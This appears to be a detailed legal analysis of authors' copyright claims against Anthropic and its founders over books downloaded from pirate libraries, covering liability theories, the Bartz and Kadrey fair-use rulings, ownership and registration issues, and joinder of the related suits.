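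Chhabria distinguished between distributing a book and helping someone else copy it. He wrote that Meta might have a defense to the distribution claim "based on the mechanics ...", and that the defense might not work against the contributory claim. He did not explain the defense. He may have meant that if Meta sent a peer only a tenth of a book, it might not have distributed a copy, but it still helped the peer assemble one.

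His order warns the Shakespeare plaintiffs that an individual who loses a distribution claim at judgment cannot later bring a contributory claim on the same facts. They added a contributory claim in August, but against Amodei and Mann, not Anthropic. Carreyrou's group and the related plaintiffs have pleaded both theories over the uploads. If the Shakespeare plaintiffs also want a contributory claim against Anthropic, they have until 15 January 2027 to add it.

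In August 2026 Carreyrou's company, Chicken Soup for the Soul and the publisher Cognella, which were suing Meta in three other cases, tried to disprove Meta's "inherent characteristic" argument with evidence from its rivals. They subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for details of every torrent client the two companies had used since 2019. They offered to drop those demands if the companies explained how they got the books and whether they had tried to prevent uploading, but both companies declined.

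Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson rejected the subpoenas on 10 September. He thought the plaintiffs' expert could test how torrent software works without the rivals' records, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta* (2026). Anthropic had argued that its torrent client "shows nothing about what Meta's did".

That argument will not protect Anthropic in the Shakespeare suit, where it is the defendant and its own torrent client is at issue. On 11 September, Hixson ordered Meta to give the Kadrey authors the command histories of every server it had used for torrenting. These files record what an operator typed, so they may show how someone installed the torrent client and whether anyone changed its upload settings. The Shakespeare plaintiffs could ask Anthropic for the same kind of record. As of 11 September, Chhabria had not decided whether Meta's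 alleged uploads infringed copyright.

### When a founder is personally liable

An employee who infringes copyright at work is still personally liable. The authors allege that Mann torrented the LibGen books himself, so their direct claim against him is straightforward if they can prove he did. They have to show more for the PiLiMi download, since they do not say who ran it.

Amodei is not responsible for everything Anthropic does just because he is its chief executive. But the Ninth Circuit said in *Committee for Idaho's High Desert v. Yost* (1996) that corporate officers are generally liable for wrongs they authorize, direct or take part in. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), it held Power's chief executive personally liable because he was the central figure in a scheme to access Facebook's computers without permission.

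Neither of those cases was about copyright. In a copyright case, *Subafilms v. MGM-Pathe* (1994), the Ninth Circuit held that Congress used the word "authorize" in the Copyright Act to cover contributory infringement. That suggests that approving someone else's copying is not direct infringement. Amodei can rely on *Subafilms* and the authors can rely on *Yost*, and the two decisions are not easy to reconcile.

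The authors don't have to show bad intent to prove direct infringement, but they do to prove contributory infringement. The Supreme Court made this requirement stricter in *Cox v. Sony* (2026). A jury had ordered Cox, an internet provider, to pay $1 billion because it kept serving subscribers who pirated music. The Court held that a defendant must intend the infringement, not just know about it.

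Earlier cases suggest how a plaintiff can prove intent. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court held that companies could be liable for distributing file-sharing software because they had encouraged people to use it to infringe copyright. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), it had refused to infer that makers of video recorders were responsible for piracy, since people also used the machines lawfully.

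*Cox* is probably not much of an obstacle to the claim that Amodei contributed to Anthropic's downloads. An internet provider sells the same connection to everyone and may not care what customers do with it. But Amodei allegedly approved a plan for people who worked for him to download a particular pirate library. If the authors prove this, it would be strange to say that he knew about the download but did not intend it.

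He could still argue that he believed the copying was fair use. In patent law, someone accused of encouraging infringement has a defense if they honestly believed that nobody was infringing. It isn't clear whether the same defense applies to contributory copyright infringement. If a court accepted it, the authors would have another reason to focus on what Anthropic's leaders said at the time.

The claim that Amodei and Mann helped strangers copy books is much harder to prove after *Cox*. They may have wanted only to get the books and accepted uploading as a side effect. The authors allege that Amodei approved measures to reduce the risks of the BitTorrent downloads. If those measures included limits on uploading, they would suggest that he knew about the uploading but did not want it.

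Vicarious liability might be easier for the authors to prove. It applies to anyone who could have stopped the infringement and benefited from it financially, even without knowledge or intent. Amodei could presumably have stopped a download at his own company. But the authors would have to connect his financial interest to the copying of their books, which could be difficult because their 875 works were among several million. The known summaries of their amended complaint mention only direct and contributory infringement.

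Other plaintiffs make similar allegations about the two men. The music publishers in the second Concord suit said evidence from Bartz showed that Mann personally torrented and that Amodei authorized it, according to IPWatchdog's *Music Publishers File New Piracy Suit Against Anthropic Alleging Mass Torrenting* (2026). Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell allege in their *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed on 28 August, that Mann used BitTorrent to "download and upload" millions of pirated books from LibGen.

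These suits do not independently confirm the authors' account, because both draw much of their material from the Bartz evidence. The same law firm also represents the plaintiffs in both music suits. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the Sony and Warner complaint was "recycling allegations from cases already before the courts".

### The second Concord suit

The closest ruling so far to the authors' claims against Amodei came in the music publishers' second suit. Concord, Universal and ABKCO filed it in January 2026, after Judge Lee refused to let them add torrenting claims to their first suit. The publishers allege that Anthropic torrented 714 works, and they bring claims over training and Claude's answers for 20,517 works, according to Music Business Worldwide.

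In August Anthropic and Amodei each asked Lee to dismiss part of the suit. Mann did not file a motion of his own. The table shows what the two motions challenged, as described in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026):

| Claim | Defendant | Challenged? | Argument for dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct infringement by torrenting | Anthropic | No | None |
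| Direct infringement by torrenting | Amodei | Yes | The publishers describe copying by others, not by him |
| Contributory infringement | Amodei | No | None |
| Copying lyrics to train Claude | Anthropic | No | None |
| Reproducing lyrics in Claude's answers | Anthropic | Yes | The publishers give no example |
| Removing copyright information | Anthropic | Yes | The law covers removal only from a complete work, and Anthropic never had the full compositions |

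Amodei's lawyers said the publishers had spent nearly 200 paragraphs on copying by other people and had alleged "zero facts of any unlawful copying by Dr. Amodei himself". They argued that everything the publishers said about him belonged in the contributory claim, which he did not ask the judge to dismiss. The publishers answered on 31 August, PayAuthors reports, that a chief executive who directs copying is directly liable for it, and that Amodei had directed employees to torrent LibGen and PiLiMi.

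On 4 November the court dismissed claims against both Anthropic and Amodei but allowed the publishers to amend them, according to Law360. Amodei's motion had challenged only the direct torrenting claim, so that is almost certainly the claim against him that was dismissed. Judging by its own motion, Anthropic must have won dismissal of the claim about Claude's answers, the claim about copyright information, or both. It had asked the court to dismiss the claim about Claude's answers permanently, so if that claim was dismissed, Anthropic got less than it wanted. The torrenting claim against the company should still be pending.

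The reason for Amodei's win also has to be inferred. Lee may have decided that the publishers had not given enough detail about what he did, which they could fix by adding facts. Or she may have decided that directing other people to copy isn't direct infringement, in which case even very detailed evidence of his approval would support only the contributory claim. She let the publishers amend their complaint, which slightly favors the first explanation, but judges often let plaintiffs amend.

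The Shakespeare plaintiffs' direct claim against Amodei has much the same weakness. They allege that he approved the LibGen download, overruled objections, and authorized and controlled the PiLiMi download. These allegations about giving orders are fairly specific, but they don't show that he copied a book himself. The plaintiffs added more allegations of direct infringement against him shortly after his August motion in the Concord suit, perhaps because they expected him to make the same argument here.

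Judge Pitts is free to disagree with Lee, and he may not have to address the issue in December, because none of Anthropic's known arguments for dismissal is specific to Amodei. If Amodei raises it later, the authors can rely on their contributory claim if the direct one fails. Their direct claim against Mann over LibGen should be safer, because they accuse him of running the download himself.

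## Whether building a library from pirated copies can be fair use

If Anthropic loses on the time limit, fair use is its best chance of defeating the copying claims over all 875 works. The company would normally raise fair use in its answer to the complaint, due within 14 days of losing the motion to dismiss.

Pitts could then decide the issue on summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. If they are in dispute, a jury settles them first and the judge decides whether they amount to fair use. The deadline for summary judgment motions is 29 October 2027, but Anthropic may file sooner. In Bartz, it asked for a ruling on fair use before Judge Alsup had certified the class.

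### Judge Alsup's ruling in Bartz

Alsup first had to decide how many uses of the books there were. Anthropic said there was only one, training language models. The authors said there were at least two, because Anthropic built a library and then picked books from it for training. Alsup sided with the authors in his ruling of 23 June 2025. He relied on *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the Supreme Court said that the same copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another.

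He then applied the four factors separately to the training copies, the books Anthropic had bought and scanned, and the pirated library:

| Factor | Training | Scanned books | Pirated library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Favors Anthropic | Favors Anthropic | Favors the authors |
| Nature of the books | Favors the authors | Favors the authors | Favors the authors |
| Amount copied | Favors Anthropic | Favors Anthropic | Favors the authors |
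| Effect on the market | Favors Anthropic | Neutral | Favors the authors |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Anthropic's motion denied, trial ordered |

Alsup called the training transformative, "spectacularly so". A use is transformative if it gives the copied work a new purpose or character instead of just replacing the original. He compared the models to a reader who studies good books and goes on to write different ones. He assumed, as the authors claimed, that the models had memorized books almost word for word, but reached the same result because Anthropic's filters kept the text from reaching Claude's users and the authors had not alleged that any infringing output got through. He also found copying whole books reasonable, since training a model takes billions of words.

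The authors made two arguments about market harm from training, and Alsup rejected both. They predicted a flood of competing books written with Claude. He assumed they were right, but said the complaint was no different from objecting to teaching schoolchildren to write well. They also said Anthropic had deprived them of license fees for training, but he held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to the market for such licenses.

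Anthropic's scanning program began after it hired Tom Turvey, a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, in February 2024. Turvey emailed major publishers about licensing, but let the conversations lapse and bought printed books in bulk instead. Anthropic argued that the scanning was fair because it was necessary for training. Alsup approved it on the narrower ground that Anthropic had replaced paper copies it owned with digital copies that took up less space and were easier to search. Anthropic destroyed the paper copies and kept the scans inside the company, so the number of copies did not grow. This reasoning can't apply to the pirated books, because Anthropic had no copies of its own to replace.

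Alsup found that Anthropic had acquired the pirated books to build a collection of "all the books in the world", and that training was only one of its possible uses. He compared the case to *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1992), in which a court ruled against an oil company whose scientists had copied journal articles for their personal files, even though the company had paid for the copies in its central library.

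Alsup also found that each pirated copy had replaced a purchase. Anthropic said the loss from one unsold copy was too small to count, but Alsup answered that a court must consider what would happen if everyone were free to do the same. Anthropic's own lawyer had supported this reasoning at the hearing by saying that letting people take any textbook for research "would destroy the academic publishing market". The lawyer had also accepted that a fair use would not excuse piracy if the user kept the pirated copies for other purposes. The Shakespeare plaintiffs will surely want to quote both remarks.

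Alsup considered Anthropic's messages only as evidence of what it did with the books, and did not base his decision on bad faith. He included the "slog" remark among the things Anthropic said "at the time" about its acquisitions, which supports the authors' description of it as an internal message rather than later testimony.

The Bartz ruling is less final than the *Complaint for Damages Based on Copyright Infringement* suggests. The complaint says the court has already ruled that creating the library was not fair use. Alsup did write that, but only Anthropic had asked for summary judgment, so he denied its request and ordered a trial. In doing so, he accepted the Bartz authors' version of the facts. If they had asked for judgment in their own favor, he would have had to read the evidence in Anthropic's favor.

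Alsup also did not base his decision on his remark that piracy is "irredeemably infringing" even when a fair use follows immediately. He said right afterward that he did not need to, because Anthropic had kept the books.

The result also depended partly on missing evidence. Anthropic had given the authors a spreadsheet showing which data went into which models, then took it back in April 2025. Alsup held such gaps against the company, which had the burden of proof. He declined to decide whether other copies that engineers made from the library were fair use, because he knew too little about those copies. Anthropic could have a stronger defense in the Shakespeare suit if it shows what it did with the books, though the records might also hurt its case.

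### Judge Chhabria's ruling in Kadrey

Two days later, a judge in the same court took a different view of downloading from shadow libraries. Chhabria (2025), in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, agreed that downloading and training are different uses, but held that a court must consider the download in light of its "ultimate, highly transformative purpose". Meta had downloaded LibGen and Anna's Archive, a compilation of shadow libraries, to train its Llama models. He reasoned that because the training was transformative, the downloading was too. He cited Alsup's ruling as reaching the opposite conclusion.

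The thirteen authors in that case had argued that Meta could not claim fair use because it started with pirated copies. Chhabria thought this argument was circular, because copying without permission is unlawful only if it isn't fair use. But he thought the source of the books could matter. If Meta's downloads had supported the shadow libraries, for example by earning them advertising revenue, or had helped other people get free books, that would have counted against the company. The Kadrey authors had no evidence of either, but the Shakespeare plaintiffs might if they can show that Anthropic uploaded books.

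The two judges interpreted *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) differently. In that case, a federal appeals court in New York allowed Google to scan library books and make them searchable. Chhabria cited it to show that courts judge a copy by the project it was made for. Alsup pointed out that Google had worked from authorized copies in libraries and took great care to secure the scans. The case doesn't settle their disagreement, because it didn't involve pirated copies.

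Chhabria worried much more than Alsup about harm to the market for books, which he considered the most important factor. He called Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren "inapt" because one person with a language model can produce countless books. He expected many authors to win by proving market dilution, which happens when a model helps people flood the market with similar books that take sales from the originals without copying them. Meta won anyway because the authors barely made this argument and had no evidence for it. Like Alsup, Chhabria refused to count lost license fees for training as market harm.

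The market dilution argument would help some Shakespeare plaintiffs more than others. Chhabria thought AI could seriously damage sales of typical romance and spy novels, but was less sure about memoirs, which people choose for who wrote them. On that view, Rebecca Zanetti, who writes romance and suspense, would have a better argument than Tom Shakespeare, whose readers presumably want a particular scholar's analysis.

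### How the two approaches treat the same download

Suppose Anthropic downloaded two novels from LibGen on the same day in June 2021. A few months later, it used the first to train a model. Its engineers reviewed the second, decided not to use it, and left it in the library.

Under Alsup's approach, both novelists should win their claims over the download. Anthropic could copy the first novel again for training, but that would not excuse the pirated library copy it started from.

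Under Chhabria's approach, the first novelist would probably lose unless she could prove market harm. The second novelist's case is harder to predict. Meta had also downloaded LibGen once just to see whether the books were useful, and Chhabria called this "a reasonable first step" toward training. He added that fair use does not require a company to make as few copies as possible. Anthropic could argue that it downloaded the second novel as a candidate for training and had to look at it before rejecting it.

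However, Chhabria had no evidence that Meta kept a general library. If the second novelist could show that Anthropic also wanted her book for reference, she might win even under his approach. Anthropic kept the book for years after rejecting it, which would help her show why it wanted the file in the first place.

Chhabria's approach would therefore give Anthropic a reason to reveal which of the 875 works it trained on, the kind of information it resisted giving in Bartz. Alsup found that Anthropic had trained models on at least two portions of LibGen and four of PiLiMi. Anthropic stated in the settlement that no commercial model used those files, but it could still raise this defense by pointing to models it never released. It would need some evidence connecting the books to training, and for many of them there may be none.

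### What Judge Pitts has to follow

Pitts can disagree with both rulings, because a federal trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, even in the same court, as the Supreme Court noted in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011). The two rulings also covered very few people, because Alsup ruled on fair use before he certified the class, and Chhabria's decision affects only the thirteen authors in his case.

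No appeals court reviewed Alsup's ruling. A company denied summary judgment normally can't appeal until there is a final judgment, and Anthropic settled before then.

Anthropic can almost certainly argue fair use again from the beginning, though the authors might try to stop it. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a defendant who has litigated an issue and lost can sometimes be barred from reopening it against a new plaintiff. But this requires a final decision on the issue, and *Bartz* produced only a denied motion and a settlement. The Court also told judges not to give this advantage to plaintiffs who could easily have joined the first case, and most of the *Shakespeare* plaintiffs deliberately left it.

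The authors can reopen the training issue for a similar reason, since they were not parties to Alsup's ruling on it.

Pitts must follow the Supreme Court and the Ninth Circuit, but their decisions leave room for both approaches. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), the Ninth Circuit allowed Google to make thumbnails of pictures that other websites had pirated. Anthropic can cite this to argue that a pirated source does not rule out fair use. Alsup distinguished the case because Google had copied the pictures only incidentally, while indexing the web, whereas for Anthropic "piracy was the point". The authors can cite *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), in which the Ninth Circuit allowed a company that had bought video games to copy them so it could learn how to make compatible ones.

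In May 2025, before either ruling, the US Copyright Office released a pre-publication version of a report on AI training. The Office concluded that the knowing use of pirated works should count against fair use but not settle the question by itself. It accepted market dilution as a kind of harm, as Chhabria later did. Unlike both judges, it would also count lost license fees where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. The report does not bind courts. It favors the authors overall, but it does not support their view that piracy can never be excused.

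The first US appeals court decision on AI training and fair use came on 29 September 2026, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. It concerned ROSS Intelligence, a startup that built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service. ROSS's contractors used thousands of Westlaw headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law in court opinions, to write about 25,000 memos for training the system. The trial judge found that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 of the headnotes.

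In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit that ROSS's use of the headnotes was not fair use, calling the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She reasoned that ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

The decision has limited value for the Shakespeare plaintiffs. The Third Circuit's rulings do not bind courts in California. ROSS's system did not generate text, and Claude does not replace a novel as directly as ROSS hoped to replace Westlaw. Alsup had already distinguished the trial judge's decision in the ROSS case because it did not involve generative AI.

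Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the Third Circuit stressed it was not deciding a generative AI case, but that copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning almost immediately. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) considers the ruling a warning to companies like Anthropic. He works for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners and supported the authors in Kadrey. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), criticized the ruling as a disservice to fair use.

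The authors can still use one point from the ROSS decision. ROSS's search engine showed users only passages from court opinions, never the headnotes, and ROSS lost anyway. Anthropic had argued to Alsup that copying at stages the public never sees should not count against a company with a transformative product. The ROSS decision suggests that keeping copies from public view is not enough by itself to make the copying fair use.

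### Whether later training is irrelevant

The authors' claim that any later training is "irrelevant" goes too far. It would be completely true only under the rule that Alsup suggested and then declined to apply. His decision depended on what Anthropic did with the books afterward, especially that it kept them after deciding not to train on them. The first fair use factor also concerns the purpose of the use, and a download's purpose is hard to identify without considering what the person wanted the file for.

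The more modest claim, that even if training is fair use it would not excuse keeping a free library for other purposes, is much stronger. Alsup's reasoning would extend this claim to every pirated book in the library, while Chhabria's would probably protect fewer authors, mainly those whose books Anthropic wanted for something other than training.

The authors may even need to rely on Claude's training to win. If Pitts follows Chhabria, their best argument will probably be market dilution, which is caused by a trained model rather than by stored copies of books. They would have to prove that Claude can write books like theirs, and that those books compete with their own and reduce their sales. They would also have to show that training on copyrighted books made Claude better at writing such books. The Kadrey authors had evidence on almost none of these points.

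Proving all this would take market research on several kinds of books, and opening expert reports are due on 30 July 2027. Pitts may not rule on fair use until months after that, so the authors will probably have to prepare the evidence before they know whether he considers the training relevant.

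## Which books count, and whether the authors may sue together

Even if Anthropic loses on fair use, a plaintiff must show, for each of the 875 works, that Anthropic copied it and that the plaintiff owns a right in it. To collect statutory damages, the plaintiff must also show that the copyright was registered in time. How hard this is depends largely on whether the book is on the Works List and whether its owner left the settlement properly.

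| Group | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Listed, with a valid opt-out | Eight titles by Christopher Ricci | Proving ownership |
| Listed, with a disputed opt-out | Eight works that Anthropic has singled out | The settlement may already have ended the claim |
| Listed, with a late opt-out that the Bartz judge allowed | Five books by Laura Esquivel | Adding claims over the downloads |
| Never listed | 17 more titles by Ricci | Proving that Anthropic had a copy |

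### The listed books

Ricci, the mystery writer, is in a good position on his eight listed titles because the class's lawyers could list a book only after matching it to the LibGen or PiLiMi files and to a timely registration. Evidence rules generally bar using a settlement to prove that the settled claims were valid, so Ricci may have to rely on the underlying catalogs and registrations instead of the list, but those should show the same thing.

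Anthropic seems unlikely to fight hard over whether it had the listed books. Daniel Gilbert, who opted out and is suing alone in Massachusetts, accused it of copying his listed book. In response, the company admitted the LibGen and PiLiMi downloads. It also admitted that at least part of his book was in the versions it downloaded, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic says it halted a 2022 training run* (2026).

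The eight works that Anthropic says nobody properly withdrew from the settlement are not the same as Ricci's eight, as far as anyone has said publicly. The settlement let owners exclude one book and leave others in, so an author who meant to withdraw everything could easily have forgotten a title.

The opt-out requests should settle most of this. Gilbert has an email from the settlement administrator confirming that his request was valid and included his book. An author with a similar email for one of the eight works would have a good answer to Anthropic. Unless a co-owner filed a claim or the Bartz court agreed to help, an author without one could get nothing for that book, because the deadline for claiming a settlement payment passed in March 2026.

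Esquivel at first sued only over the alleged uploading of her five books, because the books were still in the Bartz settlement. In a footnote to the *Complaint for Damages Based on Copyright Infringement*, her lawyers said they would add her other claims if the Bartz judge let her leave the settlement. She left in July. Her lawyers have until 15 January 2027 to add the download claims, if they have not already done so. Anthropic has moved to dismiss all the authors' upload claims, so Esquivel could lose her whole case if the motion succeeds and she has not added the download claims.

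### Proving that Anthropic had the unlisted books

It is harder to say whether Ricci's other 17 titles count. The suit includes at least 32 such works: those 17, the four unlisted books by Boo Walker, and the eleven by Brenda L. Thomas.

Anthropic may have had a book even if it isn't on the list. The class excluded books that Anthropic got only from Books3 and books that didn't meet its ISBN or registration conditions. But some books are probably unlisted because they weren't in the downloads.

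Publication dates can rule some books out. Nolan Bushnell, for example, co-wrote books published in 2013 and 2023, and he is suing only over the first. Anthropic could not have downloaded the second in 2022. The same would be true of any of Ricci's titles that came out after July 2022.

An author can find some evidence about older books without Anthropic's help. Gilbert's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) cites a LibGen record showing that someone added his book, *Hacking World of Warcraft*, on 4 June 2011, ten years before Anthropic's download, and gives the file's hash. Ricci could look for similar records of his 17 titles. They would show that LibGen had the books, but Anthropic may not have taken every file. Gilbert also has the Works List to connect his book to Anthropic.

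The best evidence would be Anthropic's own copies of the collections, if it still has them. Someone could search them for each book's title and hash, or for a few sentences from its text in case the catalog entry is wrong. Books3 is easier to check because it was a public dataset and other people have copies.

Anthropic can object, as it did in the Carreyrou suit, that authors should connect their books to its downloads before they sue. The objection has some merit for the unlisted titles, especially Thomas's, which she could not yet document when she sued. But discovery about the downloads is going ahead, so a search could settle the matter with fairly little effort. If it finds no copy of a book, the author should drop the claim over that book.

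### Who may sue for a book

Section 501(b) of the Copyright Act lets the "legal or beneficial owner" of an exclusive right sue over infringements that took place while they owned it. The legal owner is whoever holds title to the right, often a publisher. A beneficial owner is typically an author who transferred the right in return for royalties and so loses money when someone copies the book without paying.

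Writing a book does not always give the author the right to sue over it. In *Warren v. Fox Family Worldwide* (2003), the Ninth Circuit held that a composer who had written television music as work for hire was not a beneficial owner, even though his contract gave him royalties. A copyright owner also cannot transfer the right to sue by itself. In *Silvers v. Sony Pictures* (2005), the same court rejected a claim by a writer who had received the right to sue over a script but no share in the copyright.

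The 67 works that Anthropic disputes because they are registered to somebody other than the plaintiff make up just under 8 percent of the total. They could fall into any of the groups in the table. A registration made within five years of publication counts as initial evidence of the facts in it, including who owns the copyright. The plaintiff can rebut that evidence, and there are several innocent explanations:

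- **The publisher registered the book.** The author can still sue if the contract pays royalties, and can rely on the publisher's registration.
- **The author's own company registered it.** The plaintiffs include some authors together with their companies, such as Wahida Clark and Wahida Clark Presents Publishing LLC, which should help if the company is the owner.
- **The author got the rights back later.** An author who recovered the rights in 2024 would not have been the legal owner in 2021, but may have been a beneficial owner at the time.

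Co-authors raise fewer problems, because courts generally let one co-owner sue without the others. Some co-authors are already suing together, including Bushnell and Gene Stone, who wrote *Finding the Next Steve Jobs*.

The original complaint gives little of this detail. The authors describe themselves as "copyright owners, or co-owners" and say they have standing "as a copyright claimant". A claimant is the person a registration names as owner, so the phrase poorly explains their standing to sue over books registered to someone else. An exhibit lists each work's title, author and registration number, but not how the plaintiff came to own the rights.

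Anthropic also wants the authors to identify absent owners so that those owners get notice of the suit. The request is reasonable because Section 501(b) lets a court require notice to anyone with a recorded interest in the copyright, and makes notice mandatory for anyone whose interest the decision is likely to affect. Anthropic also would not want to pay an author and then face a second claim from the publisher. The three partial withdrawals that PayAuthors reported suggest that at least some of Anthropic's objections are correct.

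Gilbert has done for one book roughly what Anthropic wants the Shakespeare plaintiffs to do for 67. The registration of *Hacking World of Warcraft* names Wiley as the owner. Gilbert quotes his publishing contract, says that he gets 85 percent of the authors' royalties, and shows that he gave Wiley notice. His co-author has signed a promise not to sue Anthropic over the book. Gilbert's complaint is 17 pages long and covers one book, while the original Shakespeare complaint covers nearly 500 books in 114 pages. The Shakespeare plaintiffs can probably fill the gap by finding and adding contracts and letters returning their rights.

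### Why the registration date matters

Registration is voluntary, but Congress wanted a public record of who owns what, so it gave owners a reason to register early. Under section 412 of the Copyright Act, owners can generally recover statutory damages and legal fees only if they registered the book before the infringement. Registration within three months of publication also counts, even if the infringement came first.

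Suppose a novel came out in 2018 and Anthropic downloaded it from LibGen in June 2021. If the novelist registered it in 2019, she can ask for statutory damages. If she registered it in December 2021, she can still sue in federal court, but she would have to prove her actual loss and pay her own lawyers, so few people in her position would.

A second download might not help her. In *Derek Andrew v. Poof Apparel* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a series of ongoing infringements of the same kind begins with the first one. If Anthropic also took the novel from PiLiMi in July 2022, it could argue that this only continued what it had started in 2021. The same rule could hurt an author who registered in April 2021 if her book was in Books3, which Anthropic allegedly downloaded in January or February of that year.

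Some unlisted books can still qualify for statutory damages. The class covered only books registered within five years of publication, but section 412 has no such limit. The owner of a book published in 2010 and registered in 2017 was outside the class but could seek statutory damages for a download in 2021. She would have to do more to prove ownership, because a judge can decide how much weight to give a registration made more than five years after publication.

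Anthropic can check the registration dates against the Copyright Office's records, so these disputes should not need much testimony.

### One hundred claims in one suit

The Shakespeare plaintiffs can sue together under Rule 20 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires their claims to arise from the same transaction or series of transactions and to share a question of law or fact. Each claim remains separate, so Ricci could win while Esquivel loses. Writer Beware notes that each plaintiff is demanding a separate jury trial, and that some news coverage called this kind of joint action "unorthodox".

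The authors seem to meet the test. They are all suing the same company and the same two founders over the same few downloads. Their claims all raise the question of whether the library was fair use. Judge Alsup's view that Anthropic's downloading had wronged the whole class also helps them, although he was applying the rules for class actions.

Anthropic could answer with *Coughlin v. Rogers* (1997), in which the Ninth Circuit approved splitting up a suit by 49 people over delays in their immigration cases. The government would have had to explain each delay separately. The Shakespeare plaintiffs also differ in their contracts, their registrations and what they knew about the downloads. But the downloading was a shared event, unlike the immigration delays.

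As far as is publicly known, Anthropic has not asked Judge Pitts to split the suit by plaintiff. He could do so on his own under Rule 21, which lets a judge separate claims at any time. If he did, the time limit for suing should not automatically bar the separated plaintiffs' claims. In *Rush v. Sport Chalet* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a judge must consider the harm to wrongly joined parties before choosing to dismiss their claims instead of separating them.

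The jury demands do not necessarily mean a hundred trials. The Supreme Court held in *Feltner v. Columbia Pictures* (1998) that each plaintiff is entitled to have a jury decide the size of a statutory award, but one jury can decide several plaintiffs' awards. Pitts could also hold a single trial on what Anthropic did and why, then hear evidence about individual books. Another option is to try a few authors' claims first, so both sides can use the results to negotiate over the rest.

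### The order that split the Carreyrou suit

Pitts has already split up one joint suit by authors who opted out, but for a reason that does not apply here. Carreyrou's group filed that suit in December 2025 against six AI companies and later added Apple and Nvidia. It is now called *Cambronne v. Anthropic*, after Carreyrou's company. The claims against OpenAI and Meta had moved elsewhere by June 2026, and the remaining companies asked to be sued separately.

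Pitts agreed on 8 June, nine days before the Shakespeare plaintiffs filed. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motions to Sever* (2026), he found no common transaction behind the claims against the different companies. The companies had trained on different mixtures of data at different times between 2020 and 2024, so some might also have a time-limit defense that others lacked. Using the same pirate source did not connect them. They were competitors, and the authors had not alleged a conspiracy.

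The authors argued that the companies were all part of an industry-wide pattern of taking books from pirate libraries. Pitts rejected this and added that he would have separated the claims even if the authors had met the test for joining them. He removed the five other companies and kept Anthropic in the case only because the authors had named it first.

He was applying the part of Rule 20 about joining defendants. The Shakespeare plaintiffs rely mainly on the part about joining plaintiffs. The test is similar, but the facts here are very different. They are suing three defendants, but allege that Anthropic, Amodei and Mann all took part in the same downloads. The order did not decide whether a hundred authors can sue one company together.

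Part of the order's reasoning helps the Shakespeare plaintiffs. Pitts contrasted the Cambronne claims with a case in which the court had allowed joinder because every claim was against the same agency and concerned the same detention center. The Shakespeare suit looks much more like that case. But Pitts also stressed his broad discretion to separate claims, and he could use it if the individual ownership disputes became unmanageable.

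### The other opt-out suits

Five related suits by other authors and publishers are also before Pitts:

| Suit | Filed | Plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|
| Cambronne | 22 December 2025 | Carreyrou's company and four other authors still suing Anthropic |
| Cognella | 4 May 2026 | A publisher suing over 156 works |
| Chicken Soup for the Soul | 7 May 2026 | The publisher of the book series |
| Cruz | Mid-May 2026, judging by its case number | Cruz and others |
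| Kwon | 15 May 2026 | 34 plaintiffs, including the novelists R. O. Kwon and Chang-rae Lee |

Chicken Soup for the Soul first sued in March over hundreds of its books, naming the same eight companies as Carreyrou's group, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Chicken Soup’ Publisher Adds to Copyright Suits of AI Giants* (2026). According to Anthropic's motion of 8 May, Judge Chhabria split that suit in April without being asked and called the need to do so "obvious". The publisher then sued Anthropic separately.

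*Kwon v. Anthropic* (2026) is the closest of the five to the Shakespeare suit in form, because dozens of plaintiffs are jointly suing Anthropic alone. If Pitts objected to joint suits of this kind, *Kwon* would also be at risk.

On 3 August, Pitts signed the *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs' Administrative Motion to Set Consolidated Briefing Schedule* (2026), which put all five suits on one timetable. Each side had to combine its arguments on dismissal in a single brief. The hearing for the five suits is on 17 December, the same day as the hearing in the Shakespeare suit, which has its own briefs and different lawyers.

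The Cambronne plaintiffs and Anthropic have also agreed to try private mediation and asked for a deadline of 14 June 2027. PayAuthors' *Joint filing* (2026) explains that the court requires parties to choose a way to try to resolve their dispute, so this is not a sign that a settlement is close.

Gilbert's suit differs from the others. He filed it in Massachusetts on 26 May 2026 and represents himself, according to PayAuthors' *An author who opted out of the Bartz settlement sues Anthropic* (2026). Like the Shakespeare plaintiffs, he says his claim is about the downloading, not training.

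He also wants to keep Wiley from taking half of anything he wins. Under their contract, Wiley may sue over an infringement, and the two then split what is left after expenses. If the author asks Wiley to pursue a claim and it doesn't, he can sue at his own expense and keep everything. Gilbert asked Wiley to decide within 30 days and says it did not respond in time. In June, Wiley told him it had already submitted a claim in the settlement.

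Wiley could argue that filing a settlement claim counted as pursuing the infringement. Gilbert has the better argument on the facts he gives. The administrator received his opt-out on 8 January, before Wiley received his request, and Wiley's claim could no longer bring in any money for the book. The dispute depends on the wording of one contract, but other authors who opted out may have similar clauses and could owe their publishers a share of anything they win from Anthropic.

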